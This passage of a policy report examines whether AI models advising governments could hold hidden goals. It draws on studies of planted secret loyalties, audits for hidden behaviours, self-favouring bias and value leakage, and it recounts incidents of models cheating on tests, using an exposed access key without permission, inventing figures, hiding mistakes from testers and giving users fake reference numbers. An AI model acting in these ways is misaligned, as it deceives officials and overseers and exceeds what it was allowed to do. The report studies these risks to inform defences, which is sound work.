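Any tester also needs to know which version of the model an official used. Carvão and colleagues advise agencies to record the model, the version, the prompts and any staff checks. Without these records, a later test may examine a different model or version. Anyone can put Peter Kyle's question about small British firms to the current ChatGPT with one word changed, but if OpenAI has withdrawn the version he used, nobody outside the company can find out what that version would have told another minister.

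## Whether it matters that the model may have a goal

Newspaper owners, generals, lobbyists and intelligence informants all have goals. The exile group that supplied defectors before the Iraq war openly wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. Officials know that most of their sources have goals and try to allow for them. An AI model's goal would therefore be a new problem only if it worked differently from the goals of human sources.

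A goal here means only that the model steers consistently in one direction, which doesn't require it to be conscious or to want anything. A line in its standing instructions could be enough to give it a goal.

### One goal in every conversation

A human agenda usually weakens as more people become involved in promoting it. A shipbuilder that wants a bigger navy has to hire people to visit each legislator, and those people have views and careers of their own. Even a ministry's staff disagree about what the ministry needs. Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so a goal in the weights is present in every conversation, however many officials use the model.

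Copies with the same goal would also favour the same side of a tax bill without exchanging messages that somebody might find. More complicated schemes may still need messages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, OpenAI's models used an internal software repository as a message board during testing, sharing the exploits that eventually led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a website for AI developers. Those messages left a record, but a hundred separate answers about a tax bill would each look like ordinary advice.

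A model's goal can also stay inactive until an important decision. Human infiltrators can wait too, but they have to keep up a pretence for years, and they may lose their post or change their mind. A model that behaves normally in all but a few situations doesn't need to pretend. However, developers often replace models and governments switch suppliers, so a goal that stayed inactive until the next war might belong to a model that nobody used any more, unless its successor had the same goal.

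In an example made up for this report, a group of officials decides on a measure by majority vote. Each is equally likely to vote for or against it, independently of the others, so it passes half the time. An adviser then makes some or all of them five percentage points more likely to vote for it.

| Who pushes whom | Chance of passing with 9 officials | Chance of passing with 101 officials |
|---|---|---|
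| Nobody | 50% | 50% |
| An adviser pushes one official | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| A common adviser pushes everyone | about 62% | about 84% |
| Two rival advisers push everyone in opposite directions | about 50% | about 50% |

The push has more effect in the larger group because it adds up across votes, while random differences between votes tend to cancel out. With 101 officials, it adds about five votes on average, which is as much as the total typically varies by chance. Getting the same result by controlling votes outright would take nine or ten of them. In a group of nine, controlling a single vote would raise the chance of passing to about 64%, slightly more than the model achieves by nudging everyone. A shared AI adviser with a goal is therefore more worrying in a legislature than in a small committee, where winning over one member works just as well.

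The example leaves out party discipline. If all 101 officials always voted the same way, the push would raise the chance of passing only to 55%, and the figure for real legislatures falls somewhere between that and 84%. The example also assumes a close vote. If each official had only a 40% chance of supporting the measure, the same push would raise its chance of passing from about 2% to about 16%. Nobody has measured whether a model can move officials' votes by five points. In the American experiment described earlier, models not told to argue a case had no detectable effect on voters' opinions.

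A model with no goal could influence officials just as strongly by making a mistake, but its mistakes wouldn't consistently favour one side. Across a hundred close votes in the larger group, a party favoured by the model's goal would win about 84, while a party relying on the model's random mistakes would win about 50. Human advisers' goals partly cancel out, as in the last row of the table, but if everyone uses one model, the opposing influence has to come from somewhere else.

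### Instructions from a developer or owner

The simplest way to give a model a goal is to tell it what to favour. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites a public example from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The company's head of engineering said that someone had changed the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, to make it disfavour sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A newspaper owner can also order editors to drop such stories, but the editors know about the order and can resign over it.

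Finke and Casper also tested whether models favour the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and asked about the stories in 25 different ways. Other models scored how favourable the answers were. The researchers checked whether each company's models answered more favourably about its own controversies than about other companies', after adjusting for how bad each story was and how favourable each model's answers were in general.

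On their scale, a score of 1 would mean that a company's models were always entirely favourable to it and entirely unfavourable to the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear bias. At each of the four companies with a bias, the newest model was the least biased. This may be progress, or newer models may more often recognise that they are being tested.

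These scores are small, and an official could mostly avoid the problem by not asking a company's model about that company. That is harder for officials who regulate AI. Finke and Casper showed DeepSeek V4 Pro a report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether DeepSeek should face more regulation. The model answered no and added that OpenAI was facing lawsuits over its own data collection. They chose this answer because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek, but a legislator could easily ask the same question, and the answer reads like a reasonable argument.

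Finke and Casper can't tell where the bias comes from. A company may have intended it or caused it by accident, for example by training the model on text written by its own employees. The model may also have developed the tendency itself. A government that discovered such a bias would not know whether the company had biased the model on purpose or whether it was a fault the company would want to fix.

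### Loyalties that someone plants in secret

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that AI researchers should prioritise studying secret loyalties and defending against them. A model could be secretly loyal to a foreign state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful person. An open loyalty, such as a rule in a developer's published guidelines, is easier to deal with because critics and customers can object to it.

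Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper, sorts secret loyalties by how often they are active and how much freedom the model has in serving them. They range from narrow loyalties, where a specific trigger sets off one fixed action, to broad ones, where the model continually looks for chances to help its favoured actor and uses its own judgement about how. Policy advice would be most at risk from the broad kind, since nobody can predict years ahead which bills will matter to the actor. Researchers have so far planted fairly narrow loyalties, and it is an open question whether anyone can reliably create broad ones. Training often has unintended side effects, which are as much of a problem for a saboteur as for an honest developer.

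The paper gives one example from a model in public use, which consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok and the person was Musk. xAI called the behaviour unintended, and if that is true, it wasn't a planted loyalty. It still means that a widely used product deferred to its owner on political questions, although no instruction told it to. Outsiders found out and wrote about it. When Finke and Casper gave a later Grok model a blog post about the affair and asked how they should change their dealings with xAI, it replied that no changes were needed. (This was another of the unusually favourable answers.)

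The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes how a model that analyses intelligence could overlook evidence against an actor it secretly favours. This would be harder to notice than a false claim, because the official wouldn't know that anything was missing. A human analyst can withhold a report too, but colleagues who have read the same file may ask what happened to it.

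### Looking for a planted goal

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested how well an automated auditor can find hidden behaviours. They made 56 versions of an openly available model, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to admit to those behaviours. Two of the behaviours are close to what governments fear: a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

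The auditor, itself an AI model, questioned each of the 56 models and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an audit as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. Adding the best tool, which used another model to produce many varied prompts, raised this to 58%, while adding the worst lowered it to 22%. Tools for examining a model's internal workings did less well than the best prompting tools, so access to a model's weights may help a government less than it hopes.

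How the researchers had planted the behaviour strongly affected how often the auditor found it. In one of the easier versions of the model that opposed AI regulation, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the best tools. In the hardest group of models, the auditor succeeded 22% of the time on average, and hardly any tool helped.

These results could be too pessimistic, since the auditor was a fairly small model with a limited budget, and a team of specialists with several months might do much better. But the auditor also had the information that every model had something to find. A government wouldn't have that information, and would have to investigate ten suspicions about a model that might be honest. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planting a behaviour changes only a small part of a model's internal workings, which may make it easier to find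 than behaviours that emerge across more of the model.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small models a secret loyalty to one politician. Auditors who could only query the models mostly missed the loyalty, though they did slightly better when they knew which politician it favored. Checks of the training data flagged it. The models were trained to encourage extreme acts in rare situations, so the result doesn't carry over directly to slanted policy advice. It does suggest that governments should ask for checks on training data, which usually only the developer can carry out.

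Kwon and colleagues point out that a planted loyalty benefits somebody specific. Auditors can therefore list the people and states with a motive and check whether the model treats any of them differently from similar ones, which they can't do for most other faults. The list for a model that advises a national government is probably not very long. But auditors also have to guess the situations in which the loyalty shows, and the number of tests grows quickly if they try every suspect in every situation.

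An auditor checking a model for a planted loyalty may also be suspected of planting it, a conflict of interest that Dillingham and colleagues describe. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the access that lets a government check a model can also let it shape the model. It thinks AI companies might welcome an evaluator outside the executive branch, such as the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty could reply that the evaluator would find it. At AuditBench's success rates, that reply would overstate the chance of detection, but it may still deter an official who has a career to lose.

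### Aims that arise in training

A model can also acquire an aim that nobody chose. In training, developers reward a model when its results look good to them, and results obtained by cheating can look good. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all of them tried to cheat, for example by searching for ready-made answers or getting round network restrictions. The models did not reliably report this when the testers asked. An official therefore can't rely on a chatbot's own answer about whether it has been honest.

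*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on advice. In one test, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, then mentions a bet that will send a donation to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates moved towards the side that helped the good cause. Claude models often revised their figure several times until it crossed the threshold, while stating in their reasoning that they were giving an honest estimate. Qwen and Gemini models more often said that they were aiming for the donation.

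In a more realistic test, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was OpenAI. It often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and one of Google's was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies on these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

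A civil servant who approves of a programme may also skew its cost estimate, but ten civil servants approve of different programmes, and an official who knows them can guess which ones each favours. Unlike sycophancy, the bias in these tests follows the model's preferences rather than the user's, so it would push every official in the same direction. Betley and colleagues say the biases were often small and that they did not test high-stakes real-world tasks. Their experiments show that a model's preferences can affect its advice without the user being told, but they do not show that any model has a political programme.

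### Deception and unauthorised action in 2026

Outside such tests, the clearest cases of misconduct involve models trying to finish a task. Engadget describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, a model answering routine questions about earnings in a California county used someone's exposed access key without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it invented them and attributed them to a legitimate source. In another, a model in training repeatedly left notes for later versions about hiding mistakes from testers.

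Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, wrote in August that agents in a British evaluation had also taken unauthorised actions online. InfoCom's *Αυξημένα περιστατικά παραπλανητικής συμπεριφοράς από τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, found nearly 700 cases in ordinary use, rather than in tests, in which chatbots or agents had ignored instructions, evaded safeguards or deceived people. In one case, Grok told users for months that it was forwarding their suggestions to its developers, and gave them invented reference numbers, although it had no way to forward anything.

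The centre counted five times as many cases by March as in October, but it collected them from posts on the social network X, so some of the increase may be due to more people using agents and complaining about them. The evidence about unreleased models is the least certain. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that the most advanced internal systems give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

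None of these incidents shows a model steering policy advice for its own ends. Invented earnings figures could badly mislead a minister, but the model made them up to finish a job, and they had no consistent political direction. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who led the centre's study, compares today's models to unreliable junior employees and worries about what more capable ones would do. The comparison seems about right for policy advice too. The models in these incidents acted without permission and concealed it, and a model with a political aim would need to do both. But the incidents provide no evidence of a stable policy aim that lasts from one conversation to the next.

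### Rivals and staff as checks

People who think goals in models matter little reply that officials never act on one source alone. If a model favours its maker, there is no reason to expect a rival company's model to favour that same company. Finke and Casper's results support this. Four of the seven companies had models that showed a bias, in each case towards their own maker, and the other three companies' models showed no clear bias. An official who asked models from two or three companies about regulating DeepSeek would probably see some disagreement.

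This reply fails when the rivals have the same bias. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked for recommendations in several domains repeatedly ranked AI options first. The paper doesn't test advice to governments, but if the pattern extends to public spending, a science minister who consulted three suppliers could get three recommendations to fund AI and might take them for independent agreement. A human adviser from outside the industry would be a better check here than a fourth model.

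Staff are a stronger check when they know the subject. A tax specialist who has worked on pensions for twenty years will question a strange recommendation wherever it came from. But overworked staff may ask an AI model to check the first model's draft, and the second model may not be neutral. When Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade texts that a single model had written, the agents gave higher marks to texts labelled as a more capable model's. Anthropic's agent also preferred texts labelled as an Anthropic model's to those labelled as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's agent had the opposite preference on one of two sets of texts. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

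### Events and traces

Events can eventually expose bad advice. If a model predicts that a new road will cost £2 billion and it costs £4 billion, the finance ministry will trust its next estimate less. This constrains a model whose goal affects many such predictions. The constraint is much weaker when nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise, as when a minister dismisses a loyal adviser. The loss of trust also comes too late to prevent a decision that nobody can reverse, and the trusted-adviser story depends on the model misleading the politician only once.

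The best reply is that a goal that affects many conversations leaves traces in all of them. In the voting example, the model has to push on every vote to win 84 of a hundred, and each push gives a tester another chance to measure the bias. Anyone with access to the model can question it again, whereas a human conspiracy on that scale might leave little evidence except its members' memories. Finke and Casper found a bias of only a few per cent this way, using stories and prompts they chose themselves, without the companies' help.

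Somebody has to test the model directly, because officials can't rely on noticing the traces themselves. In the larger group, the favoured side would win about seventeen of twenty close votes, and its opponents would certainly notice. But they would probably credit better organisation or a popular leader, because legislators rarely know beforehand that a vote is as close as a coin toss.

Testing is less likely to reveal a goal that is rarely active. Suppose a goal affects one conversation in a thousand. A tester who tries a thousand random questions has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and otherwise will most likely see one or two odd answers that look like ordinary errors. A goal that rarely affects answers also has less influence, so for most policy, a goal active often enough to be dangerous is also active often enough to be noticed. This protection is weakest for a few very large decisions.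 A model that slanted only its advice on going to war might need to give that advice only once, and a tester would have to think of that question in advance to detect the slant.
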